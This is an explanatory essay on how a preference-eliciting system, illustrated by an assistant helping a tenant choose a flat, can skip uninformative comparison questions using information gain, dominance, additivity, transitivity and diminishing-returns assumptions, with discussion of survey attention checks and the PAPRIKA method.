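# Using What Is Known About Human Preferences to Ask Fewer Questions

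## What makes a preference question uninformative

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions. It developed in decision analysis and marketing science, and is now a routine step in building recommender systems, robots and language models that act on people's wishes. The usual method is the comparison question, which asks a person which of two options they prefer. Each answer takes time, and some questions are unnecessary because much about human preferences is already common knowledge. For example, tenants would rather pay less rent, and few people want a longer commute for its own sake. Identifying the unnecessary questions requires a measure of what an answer is worth.

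### Comparisons and their price

A system could ask people for a demonstration or a score out of ten, but comparisons are popular because they take less effort. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that in some domains people found comparing easier than scoring, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. In that study, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and 700 answers were enough to train a simulated robot on a typical task.

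A human judgement costs more when the judge has to read two long texts and know something about their subject than when it takes three seconds. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human judgement costs about one dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs roughly half a million dollars. AI judgements have replaced some of the human work, but leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert explains this with the rule of thumb that human answers are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI answers are consistent but share the same systematic errors.

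Better algorithms have not removed the problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes good preference data as expensive and slow to collect, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls collecting comparisons a critical bottleneck. Part of the expense is waste. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) report in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* that the common practice of drawing pairs at random makes poor use of a small budget, and that choosing pairs adaptively reduces redundancy. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* mention possible savings of 80% of the annotation cost. That figure will vary a great deal with the task, but it gives an idea of how many answers may add very little.

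### A tenant, four attributes and two hypotheses

Suppose an AI assistant is helping a tenant to choose a flat. It describes each flat by four attributes: the monthly rent, the commute, the number of rooms and a fire-safety grade from 0 to 5. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The simplest useful one is a weighted sum:

$$u(\text{flat}) = -w_1 \cdot \text{rent} - w_2 \cdot \text{commute} + w_3 \cdot \text{rooms} + w_4 \cdot \text{fire safety}$$

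Here rent is in hundreds of pounds and the commute in tens of minutes. Each *w* is a weight, which sets how much one attribute counts. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use a linear function like this for recommender systems, but concede that it may be too restrictive when the attributes are visible properties of the items, as they are here. For example, it doesn't fit a tenant who has no use for a seventh room, because it gives every extra room the same value, but it is adequate for the arithmetic here.

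Before the person answers any questions, the assistant has only a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights that person might have. In recommender systems, the prior typically comes from past interactions with other users. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the rent weight is 1 and there are only two kinds of tenant, each with a prior probability of one half. The "time-saver" has a commute weight of 2, so spending ten fewer minutes a day on the train is worth £200 a month. The "money-saver" has a commute weight of 0.5, so the same ten minutes is worth £50 a month.

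Now the assistant asks about two flats with the same number of rooms and the same fire-safety grade. Flat A costs £1,000 and is 40 minutes from work. Flat B costs £1,200 and is 20 minutes away. Leaving out the attributes that are the same for both flats, the time-saver's utility is −18 for A and −16 for B, so he or she prefers B by 2. The money-saver's utility is −12 for A and −13 for B, a preference for A by 1.

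Real people do not choose the higher number every time. They misread, hesitate, or weigh things a little differently on Tuesdays. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still presents as the common choice for preference data:

$$P(\text{B over A}) = \frac{e^{u(B)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(B)-u(A))}}$$

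In this formula, the chance that a person picks the option with higher utility depends only on the difference in utility. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4.6 gives 99%. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a probability of winning. The formula questionably implies that people almost never err when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the choice is. This caps the probability of any answer at 95%.

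In the plain version, a time-saver picks flat B with probability 0.88 and a money-saver with probability 0.27. If the tenant picks B, the assistant applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The product is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the time-saver and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for the money-saver, so after rescaling, the time-saver hypothesis has a probability of about 77%. This updated distribution, called the posterior, serves as the prior for the next question. If the tenant had picked flat A, the probability of the time-saver hypothesis would have fallen to 14%.

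### What an answer is worth

Moving from 50% to 77% is plainly progress, and information theory supplies a unit for it. The uncertainty, or entropy, of anything with two possible outcomes is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability of one of them. With logarithms to base 2, the form that *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) applies to pairwise comparisons, the unit is the bit. An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has none.

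Information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. Before the question, the assistant's uncertainty about the tenant's type is 1 bit. If the tenant chooses B, 0.78 bits remain, and if the tenant chooses A, 0.58 bits remain. The assistant expects B with probability 57% and A with probability 43%, so the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.70 bits and the information gain is 0.30 bits.

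There is a second way to do the same calculation, and it is the more revealing one. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearrange the definition into a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

The first term is how unsure the assistant is about what the tenant will say, and the second is how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew the weights. For flats A and B the terms are 0.98 and 0.68, so their difference is again 0.30. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on robots that learn from human choices, interprets the second term as the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question therefore has an answer that the system cannot guess and the person can give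 without much doubt.

### Predictable, implied and random answers

A question can therefore be uninformative because the system can already predict the answer, or because the answer depends more on chance than on preference. The table shows the calculation for four questions. Each row describes the second flat relative to the first.

| Second flat | Time-saver picks it | Money-saver picks it | Uncertainty of the answer | Information gain |
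|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 dearer, 20 minutes nearer | 88% | 27% | 0.98 bits | 0.30 bits |
| £460 cheaper, otherwise alike | 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| £200 dearer, 20 minutes nearer, after four choices of the nearer flat | 88% | 27% | 0.54 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Alike in every attribute | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

**The answer is predictable.** Asking whether a tenant would like to save £460 a month on an otherwise identical flat yields no information, because both kinds of tenant take the cheaper flat equally often and the occasional refusal is accidental. More generally, the information gain can't exceed the uncertainty of the answer, since the second term in the formula is never negative. An answer that the assistant expects with 99% probability can carry at most about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an evenly split one. It would therefore take at least 13 such questions to yield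 as much as one question that gains the full bit.

That zero holds only for the two hypotheses in the prior. Some tenants might refuse a very cheap flat because they suspect something is wrong with it. If the assistant's prior had included them, a refusal would be informative. One with a probability of 1%, for example, would carry 6.6 bits of surprise. The expected information gain would still be small, because it is an average over possible answers and refusals would be rare. Background knowledge saves questions by making answers predictable, so if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete, the assistant may skip questions it should have asked.

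A preference question is uninformative when earlier answers already imply its answer. If the tenant has faced the trade of £200 for 20 minutes four times, with different flats, and has taken the nearer flat every time, the probability of the time-saver hypothesis is now above 99%. A fifth such question yields about 0.01 bits, even with new addresses. Only the differences between the flats enter the formula, so £900 and 35 minutes against £1,100 and 15 minutes is the same question as before. The Stanford slides make the general point that repeated measurement in one direction brings diminishing gains. A question about rooms against rent would still be worth asking if the weight on rooms were also uncertain.

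The assistant still cannot be sure of the fifth answer, which has an uncertainty of 0.54 bits, nearly all of it from the tenant's own inconsistency. Without noise, a single choice of the nearer flat would settle the matter and would also imply that the tenant would pay £150 for the same 20 minutes. Real answers probably fall between these cases. Vendrov and colleagues' model, like most models of this kind, treats answers as independent given the utility function, but a tenant who remembers an earlier reply may repeat it. A repeated question is then worth even less than calculated.

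The question in the last row reveals nothing about the tenant, even though its answer has a full bit of uncertainty. The two flats agree in every attribute, so nobody can predict which one the tenant will choose. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast it should move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In theory the answer rules out half the possibilities, but the user can't see the difference between the two speeds.

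It is easy to build a system that favors uninformative questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that one popular rule for picking the next question gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options. When they tried that rule on people, participants repeatedly reported that they could not tell the options apart. Houlsby and colleagues describe a similar fault in methods that look only for the most uncertain answers. These methods can keep asking questions whose answers are mostly noise.

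Close calls can still be useful. A tenant who values ten minutes at exactly £100 has no preference between flats A and B, but tenants who value the time differently do, so the question still separates people. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that close calls are necessary, because learning exactly what a person is optimising requires decisions arbitrarily near the point where that person would switch from one option to the other. Easy questions locate that point only roughly.

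A formula in the Stanford slides shows how the two kinds of even chance differ. When a single weight is unknown, the precision that one answer adds to the estimate of it (its Fisher information) is

$$p(1-p) \cdot d^2$$

where *d* is the difference between the options on the attribute in question. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is even. For the torn tenant *d* is 2, because the commutes differ by 20 minutes, and the result is 1. For two identical flats *d* is 0, and so is the result, however unpredictable the answer may be. An even chance is worth having when it comes from two real differences that balance, and worthless when there is no difference to judge.

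A question can also have high information gain without helping the system decide what to recommend. If every flat on the market is ten minutes from work, an answer that fixes the commute weight to three decimal places will not change which flat the tenant ends up with. Vendrov and colleagues object to information gain in general because often only a small part of what a system could learn affects what it should recommend.

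### Why answers alone do not fix preferences

Every number so far rests on assumptions: a weighted sum, two candidate tenants, and the Bradley-Terry formula. There is a theoretical reason to think that a system could not drop these assumptions and rely on the answers alone, however many it had.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The reward function is what a person wants, and the planner is how the person gets from wants to actions, mistakes included. A tenant who always picks the nearer flat might dislike commuting and choose well, or might love commuting and reliably choose the flat they like least. Both accounts predict the same answer to every question the assistant could ask, so further questions cannot separate them, yet an assistant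 that believed the second would look for the most distant flat. Preferring the simpler explanation, which the paper measures by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, does not help much, because reversing both the wants and the planner turns the sensible account into the perverse one and adds very little to the program. Other absurd accounts are about as short as any explanation can be, such as that the tenant wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that the tenant's only wish is to do exactly what they do.

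The argument about perverse twins is solid, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones. This is open to doubt, because the sensible account might turn out to be the shortest way of generating the behaviour. The absurd ones, which have to be constructed from the behaviour, would then be slightly longer. Even so, the sensible account would be only a few symbols of code shorter than its perverse twin, which is a weak basis for choosing between a person's wishes and their exact opposite.

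Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a few "normative assumptions" close the gap. These are claims about what people plausibly want, or how sensibly they pursue it, that observation cannot supply. The Bradley-Terry model already includes the assumption that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher utility, which rules out a tenant who always picks the worst flat. Another such assumption is that a lower rent is never worse, which also reduces the number of questions needed.

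Such assumptions can also be too crude. Bradley-Terry treats every error as random noise, but many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for ordinary goods. Similarly, a tenant who has just viewed a flat at £2,000 may find £1,400 reasonable. An assistant that relies on Bradley-Terry alone would infer that the tenant cares little about rent.

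## Skipping pairs with a clear or implied winner

The claim that a lower rent is never worse is an instance of monotonicity, the assumption that an option never gets worse by having more of a good attribute or less of a bad one, such as rent or commuting. Monotonicity can hold for people who weight attributes very differently, because it concerns only whether more of an attribute is better or worse. It has exceptions, such as satiation, where a tenant gets a seventh room that they can't use but still have to clean. For rent, though, it is among the safest assumptions to make about people.

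Monotonicity determines the winner of every dominated pair, meaning a pair in which one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If two flats are both 20 minutes from work, but one has three rooms for £1,000 and the other has two for £1,200, the tenant will take the larger, cheaper flat whatever weight he or she gives each attribute. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, point out that when utility is a weighted sum, finding such pairs requires knowing only the sign of each weight. This does not work for an attribute such as colour, because people disagree about which colours are better.

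In many pairs, neither option is dominant. The system can still infer the winner of some of these pairs from earlier answers if it makes assumptions about how attributes combine and how consistent people are.

### Eight flats and 28 pairs

Suppose the rent is either £1,200 or £1,000, the commute either 40 or 20 minutes, and the number of rooms either two or three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible flats, and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. We name each flat by its good features, so "near and cheap" is the flat with the short commute, the low rent and two rooms.

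Dominance settles 19 of the 28 pairs. The flat with all three good features beats the other seven. The flat with none of them loses to the remaining six. Each of the three flats with two good features beats the two flats whose only good feature is one of its own two, which settles another six pairs. The remaining nine pairs all involve a trade-off.

The next reduction comes from the additive model, a utility function that adds up a separate score for each attribute. The weighted sum for the tenant was a simple case, but an additive model can also give a third room a higher score than a fourth. Let *n*, *r* and *c* be what the tenant gains from a flat being near, roomy and cheap. If two flats are both cheap, *c* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels:

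$$n + c > r + c \quad \text{exactly when} \quad n > r$$

Choosing between "near and cheap" and "roomy and cheap" is therefore the same as choosing between "near" and "roomy". Three of the nine pairs repeat others in this way, which leaves six distinct questions.

| Distinct question | Pairs of flats it covers | How the assistant settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Near, or roomy? | 2 | Asks: near |
| Roomy, or cheap? | 2 | Asks: roomy |
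| Near, or cheap? | 2 | Infers near from the two answers above |
| Near and cheap, or roomy? | 1 | Infers near and cheap, since near alone beats roomy |
| Near and roomy, or cheap? | 1 | Infers near and roomy, since roomy alone beats cheap |
| Roomy and cheap, or near? | 1 | Asks: roomy and cheap |

The cancelling step is wrong when the value a tenant places on one attribute depends on another. Someone who would work from home to avoid a long commute may prefer a third room to saving £200 a month if the flat is 40 minutes from the office, but not if it is 20 minutes away. An assistant that asked this tenant "Roomy, or cheap?" only once would get one of the two cases wrong.

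The last reduction comes from transitivity, the assumption that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In the table, the tenant first picks near over roomy. Near and cheap together must then also beat roomy, because near and cheap dominates near. The tenant next picks roomy over cheap, so near and roomy together must also beat cheap. The two answers imply that near beats cheap. The assistant then only needs to ask whether the short commute is worth more than the extra room and the lower rent combined. This tenant says that it is not, so the assistant can rank all eight flats after three questions.

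The assistant might need to ask a different tenant four questions. If the second answer had been cheap over roomy, near and cheap would both beat roomy, and the assistant would have to ask which of those two the tenant prefers. It would still need to ask whether the favourite feature outweighs the other two combined.

No procedure can finish in three questions every time. The three features can come in six orders, and in each order the favourite either outweighs the other two together or does not, which makes 12 possible rankings without ties. Three questions with two possible answers each can distinguish only eight. Starting with the hardest question is risky. If the tenant says that the short commute is worth more than the room and the saving together, one more question completes the ranking, but an unlucky series of answers can require five questions. Ties shorten the process. A tenant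 who is indifferent between near and roomy, and prefers roomy to cheap, needs only two questions.

### From 28 pairs to two billion

A computer can do this bookkeeping for much larger problems. *A new method for scoring additive multi-attribute value models using pairwise rankings* (Hansen and Ombler, 2008) introduced the PAPRIKA procedure, short for "Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives". Market researchers had tried the same idea in the 1970s but gave it up because they had no systematic way to find all the pairs whose ranking an answer implies.

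PAPRIKA begins by discarding the dominated pairs. The person then compares two hypothetical options that differ on two attributes, and picks one or says they are equal. After each answer, the software discards every pair whose winner follows from the answers so far, and selects a question likely to eliminate many others. When no two-attribute questions remain, the person can stop or continue to questions about three attributes, then four or more. Finally, the software uses linear programming, a standard technique for solving sets of inequalities, to find scores for the levels of each attribute that are consistent with every answer.

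Hansen and Ombler's large case has eight attributes with four levels each. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 possible options and 2,147,450,880 pairs. To count the dominated pairs, consider a single attribute. Flat A can be at least as good as flat B in ten ways, because there are four levels on which they can tie and six combinations in which A is better. With eight attributes there are 10⁸ ways for A to be at least as good throughout. In 4⁸ of these the two flats tie on everything and so are the same flat. The number of dominated pairs is therefore

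$$10^8 - 4^8 = 100{,}000{,}000 - 65{,}536 = 99{,}934{,}464$$

For the eight flats the same calculation gives 3³ − 2³ = 19.

The hundred million questions saved are only 4.7% of the total, compared with 68% for the eight flats. Each extra attribute makes it less likely that all the differences favour the same option. The table shows how the share of questions saved falls as attributes with four levels are added.

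| Attributes | Pairs | Dominated | Distinct questions left under the additive model | Of these, about two attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 84 (70%) | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 32,640 | 9,744 (30%) | 11,880 | 216 |
| 6 | 8,386,560 | 995,904 (12%) | 2,295,756 | 540 |
| 8 | 2,147,450,880 | 99,934,464 (4.7%) | 402,100,560 | 1,008 |

Additivity and transitivity therefore account for most of the reduction in questions. Cancelling the levels that both options share reduces the two billion undominated pairs to about 402 million distinct questions. Only 1,008 of these concern two attributes, since there are 28 ways to choose two attributes out of eight and 36 trade-offs for each. A person has to answer about 95 of the 1,008, and the other answers follow from those.

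According to *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, a page by 1000minds, which sells the software, most people can answer four to six of these questions a minute, so 95 would take roughly 16 to 24 minutes. The company now quotes fewer questions, about 25 for four attributes with three or four levels each, 42 for six attributes and 60 for eight. Some of the difference comes from having fewer levels, and some probably from better selection of questions, which has reduced the average number of questions by more than 20% in some cases. The number also depends on the person's answers, and ranged from 30 to 60 in 14 simulated runs with six attributes.

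Patients seem to like the format. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, participants saw five methods applied to a hypothetical treatment decision and rated each on a five-point scale. PAPRIKA averaged 4.0 for letting them express which treatment they preferred, while the other four averaged between 3.1 and 3.6. Participants found it somewhat more complex than simply assigning weights. These ratings measure how the methods felt to use, so a method could score well and still produce the wrong weights.

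### What two-attribute questions leave open

Stopping after the questions about two attributes leaves some pairs undecided. In the example of the eight flats, the assistant would know that the tenant prefers near to roomy and roomy to cheap. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 for the three features fit those answers, but so do 6, 3 and 2. The tenant should choose a flat that is roomy and cheap over one that is only near under the first set of scores, but not under the second. Linear programming will return one set or the other, but the tenant's answers give no reason to prefer it. More generally, the assistant still doesn't know whether one large advantage outweighs several smaller ones combined.

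Dividing an attribute into finer levels reduces the loss. Suppose the commute could also be 30 minutes, and the tenant said that cutting it from 40 minutes to 30 was worth more than a third room, and that cutting it from 30 to 20 was worth more than saving £200. Together, these answers imply that cutting the commute from 40 minutes to 20 is worth more than the room and the saving combined, although each question involved only two attributes.

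Hansen and Ombler found in simulations that the ranking after the two-attribute stage correlates very highly with the person's full ranking. Monotonicity alone makes rankings similar, however, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose one tenant has scores of 4, 3 and 2 for near, roomy and cheap, and another has scores of 2, 3 and 4. They give opposite answers to every question about two features, yet their rankings of the eight flats have a correlation of 0.81, because both put the same flats first and last and agree on most pairs in between. A better test is how often the method recommends the option the person would have chosen. An assistant with two flats left on its list can also ask about those two directly, however many attributes they differ on.

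Mistakes are a more serious problem. 1000minds promises that a person's rankings will be consistent, but PAPRIKA achieves this by never asking a question whose answer it can infer, so people have no chance to contradict themselves. Many people would do so if they had the chance. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a survey of 161 Australians, only 77% passed a test that repeated an earlier question. When one answer settles thousands of other pairs, a mistake settles many of them wrongly, and the person never sees them. The company suggests repeating some questions as a check, but then the method saves fewer questions.

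### Dominated pairs as attention checks

A dominated pair gives almost no information about a person's weights, but it may show whether the person is paying attention. Researchers in health, transport and marketing use it this way in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between hypothetical options described by their attributes. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* identifies the dominated pair and the repeated question as the two most common checks on the validity of answers in such surveys from 2018 to early 2020. The practice continues in *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, whose participants answered eight ordinary questions and one with a dominated option.

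The failure rate varies widely. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that 10 to 20% of people select dominated options. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, the rate was between 3% and 8%, depending on the profession. Bliemer and colleagues gave 360 people 16 choices each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. Fifty-one of them chose a slower or more expensive route at least once when the other route was no worse in any respect. They made 75 such choices, which is under 3% of the 2,700 dominated pairs shown to all 360 people.

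One dominated pair catches only half of the people who click at random, because they pick the better option half the time. Eight pairs would miss just one in 256. Repeated checks also help separate slips from guessing. In Bliemer and colleagues' survey, forty people chose a dominated route once, which looks like a slip, while one person did so seven times, which looks like guessing. But eight checks would double the length of a survey with eight real questions, and a respondent who sees a silly question may stop taking the survey seriously. Bliemer and colleagues suggest that such a question is probably better placed at the end of the survey than at the beginning.

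### The dispute over deleting answers

Some researchers remove everyone who fails a dominated pair. A 2004 Danish study of the value of travel time made the sixth of its nine questions a dominated pair, with the rule that a wrong answer to it meant discarding all nine answers. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, a study of walking programmes, excluded the 19.8% of its sample who chose the dominated programme, because their data might be invalid, and kept the other 802 people. If random clicking were the only reason for failing, about 40% of the original participants must have been clicking randomly, and about half of them would have passed the check and stayed in the data. Many of those who failed probably misread the question or had a reason for their choice.

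Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, object that some answers researchers label irrational are not, so deleting them may remove real preferences. Deletion can also bias the sample. If older people give such answers more often, for example, the remaining sample will underrepresent them. Deletion also leaves less data for estimation. Lancsar and Louviere add that the usual statistical models already allow for some error, so they may be able to handle these answers. In their subtitle, they ask whether researchers are investigating preferences or imposing them. If a researcher deletes every violation of monotonicity, the remaining data will necessarily be consistent with monotonicity.

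Someone can sensibly choose a dominated option when the survey leaves out an attribute that matters to them. Bliemer and colleagues imagine a driver who dislikes motorways and takes a short travel time as a sign that the route uses one. This driver wants to save time but still picks the slower road, much like the tenant who distrusts a suspiciously cheap flat. Healthcare Economist lists other explanations, such as inattention, misunderstanding the question, and using rules of thumb instead of the values shown.

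*Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* provides some direct evidence, because it asked respondents to explain their choices. In its health survey, eight of 274 respondents chose the dominated option. One picked the more expensive programme and explained that it "costs less", and another picked the less effective one because it "saves more lives". These people wanted the same things as everybody else but had misread the options, so the study describes them as careless rather than irrational. That supports monotonicity as a claim about what people want, and it is also a reason to distrust those particular answers, though not necessarily the same people's answers to other questions.

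*Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on designing these surveys, notes that there is no consensus on how to handle failed checks. The Ugandan study kept everyone, on the grounds that an apparently irrational answer may reflect a legitimate way of deciding. The Australian medication survey kept the 9% who had failed the monotonicity test because its estimates were the same with and without them. Running the analysis both ways takes little effort and shows whether the choice affects the results. Where it does, deletion seems easier to justify for someone who fails repeatedly than for someone who fails once.

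### How dominated pairs distort the weights

Dominated pairs can distort the estimated weights even when everyone answers them correctly. Bliemer and colleagues use the general form of the Bradley-Terry formula, which handles any number of options. The formula makes the chance of each answer depend only on the difference in utility. Suppose a dollar has a weight of 1.2, and two routes both take 15 minutes but cost $3 and $2. The formula then predicts that 77% of people will take the cheaper route. In the survey, 98.9% did. Matching that figure would require a weight of about 4.5 on a dollar.

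People are much more reliable here than the formula predicts, for two reasons. Part of what looks like random error in ordinary questions comes from differences between people, which do not affect the answer when one option is better for everybody. The choice is also easy because it requires no trade-off. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula for overestimating people's reliability when differences are large, but it can also underestimate their reliability when differences are small and obvious.

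Bliemer and colleagues tested the effect on 2,500 simulated travellers, each of whom made eight choices. They always took a dominant route when there was one and otherwise followed the formula, with known weights. The table compares these weights with the estimates from four sets of questions.

| Share of dominated pairs | Weight of a minute | Weight of a dollar | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
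| True values | 0.200 | 1.200 | $10.00 |
| None | 0.196 | 1.187 | $9.90 |
| 25% | 0.247 | 1.461 | $10.15 |
| 68% | 0.374 | 2.140 | $10.49 |
| 72% | 0.396 | 2.240 | $10.60 |

When two thirds or more of the pairs were dominated, both estimated weights nearly doubled, while their ratio changed by only about 5%. An assistant using these estimates would usually still recommend the right option, but it would be far too confident. For example, it would assign an 87% probability to a choice that people really make 73% of the time. It would then read too much into each answer and might stop asking questions too early.

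The survey of 360 people showed larger differences in the ratio. The estimated value of an hour was $7.33 from a questionnaire with no dominated pairs and $10.17 from one in which five of the eight pairs were dominated. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to dominance, because the questionnaires also offered different trade-offs, and Bliemer and colleagues acknowledge that learning and fatigue may have contributed.

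Removing the respondents who fail the check questions, but keeping those questions in the analysis, makes this distortion worse. When Bliemer and colleagues removed the 51 respondents who had ever chosen a dominated route, the estimated weight of a minute rose from 0.206 to 0.236 and that of a dollar from 1.40 to 1.61. The remaining answers to the dominated pairs were unanimous, so there were no longer any mistakes to partly offset the inflation.

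Bliemer and colleagues recommend designing surveys without dominated pairs. For data that already contain them, they propose a model that treats people as more decisive when one option is close to dominant. In the simulation with 25% dominated pairs, this model brought the weights back to 0.189 and 1.140. They advise against discarding the dominated pairs, because even these hold some information. One of their questionnaires consisted entirely of dominated pairs and still produced an estimate of $8.68 for the value of an hour, but that estimate is fragile because it depends on about 22 mistakes in 1,440 choices. Researchers usually leave check questions out of the estimation, as the digital health tutorial does. An assistant that chooses its own questions can likewise use an occasional dominated pair to judge whether the tenant is still reading, and estimate the weights from the other answers.

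## Satiation and diminishing returns

An assistant can infer from monotonicity that a tenant prefers three rooms to two at the same rent, but not how much the third or fourth room is worth. Two other regularities limit those values. Under diminishing returns, each additional unit adds less value than the one before. Satiation is the point past which more adds no value or does harm. Which questions an assistant can skip depends heavily on whether the excess is useless or harmful, so there are three curves to consider: value can keep rising ever more slowly, level off, or peak and then fall.

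### Three curves

The usual formula for diminishing returns is a logarithm:

$$u(x) = a \ln x$$

A logarithmic curve rises steeply at first and then more gently, but it never stops rising. Equal percentage increases add equal amounts of value, so raising an income from £20,000 to £40,000 is worth as much as raising one from £100,000 to £200,000. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, justify this for money with Weber's law, the finding that people perceive a change in proportion to the starting amount. A $100 raise means less to a financial executive than to someone on the minimum wage, but doubling their incomes might affect both similarly.

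A plateau has a different formula:

$$u(x) = a \cdot \min(x, s)$$

Here *s* is the amount that counts as enough. The curve is a straight slope up to *s* and level from there on.

When too much does harm, the simplest formula is the squared distance from a set point *t*:

$$u(x) = -w\,(x - t)^2$$

This curve peaks at *t*. In a bedroom, being two degrees too warm is as bad as being two degrees too cold, and four times as bad as being one degree off. If a whole range is equally comfortable, the curve has a flat top across that range, and distance is measured from the nearest edge.

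Some AI safety researchers want to build the goals of AI systems on this third formula. Their model is homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and hydration within healthy limits. A system with several such goals loses value when it overshoots any of them, so it has no reason to pursue one without limit. The proposal is about designing goals, not choosing questions, but a system built this way to look after people would need to know their set points and could do harm if it had them wrong.

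The table applies the three formulas to the number of rooms in a flat.

| Rooms | Diminishing returns: log₂ *x* | Plateau at three: min(*x*, 3) | Target of three: −(*x* − 3)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 3 | −4 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 3 | −9 |

The first two curves are easy to confuse. Kahneman and Deaton point out that graphs of well-being against income in dollars always bend strongly, and that people have often cited the bend as evidence that money stops mattering. But on a logarithmic curve, more money always adds some well-being. Similarly, a sixth room still adds 0.26 in the first column, but nothing in the second.

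### What each curve lets an assistant skip

Suppose a second room is worth at most £200 a month to a tenant. Under diminishing returns, a third room is worth no more than that, other things equal, so the assistant needn't ask whether the tenant would pay £250 for it.

The saving is larger when there are more rooms to value. Suppose the assistant has to value the second, third, fourth and fifth rooms at £0, £100, £200 or £300 each. With no assumption about the curve, it needs two questions per room, or eight in total. If it assumes diminishing returns, it can start by asking whether the second room is worth £300. After a yes, it asks whether the next room is worth the same amount. After a no, it lowers the amount by £100 and asks about the same room again. Three noes or four yeses settle all the values, so it never needs more than six questions.

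Returns do not always diminish. Three friends who want to share a flat have little use for a second bedroom without a third, so they value the third more than the second.

When a preference has a plateau, the assistant's main task is to find where it starts. If "enough" lies at one of eight levels, the assistant can find it with three yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the number of candidates. For flats of one to eight rooms, it first asks whether a fifth room would be of any use. If not, it asks about a third room, and then about a fourth if the third would be useful or a second if it wouldn't. If three rooms are enough, the tenant has no preference between otherwise identical flats with three or more rooms, so the assistant can skip 15 of the 28 possible pairs of sizes.

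An assistant that asks about these pairs anyway, and requires a choice, will get random answers. The options have equal utility, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, as it does for two identical flats. Suppose the second and third rooms each add 2 to a tenant's utility and later rooms add nothing. The tenant picks the larger flat 88% of the time when choosing between one room and two, or two and three, but only 50% of the time when choosing between three and four, or four and five. A weighted sum fitted to equal numbers of these four questions gives every room a utility of about 0.8, which is too low for the second and third rooms and too high for later ones. Pairs with equal utility also fail as attention checks, because a tenant who takes the smaller flat has not made a mistake.

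One solution is to accept "no preference" as an answer, as PAPRIKA does. Another is to make the larger flat more expensive. If a fourth room costs £100 a month more, a tenant who has no use for it has a reason to refuse. This finds when another room stops being worth £100 a month, rather than when it stops being worth anything, but the first is probably more useful for choosing a flat.

Dominance reverses once an attribute exceeds its target range. A tenant whose ideal is three rooms prefers four rooms to six at the same rent, although monotonicity would favour the six-room flat. With the squared formula and flats of one to eight rooms, the larger flat is worse in 22 of the 28 pairs, better in four and equally good in two. An assistant that skipped all 28 questions and assumed the larger flat was better would be wrong about most pairs. It can use dominance again if it replaces the number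 of rooms with the distance from the tenant's ideal, but it must first find that ideal, which varies between tenants.

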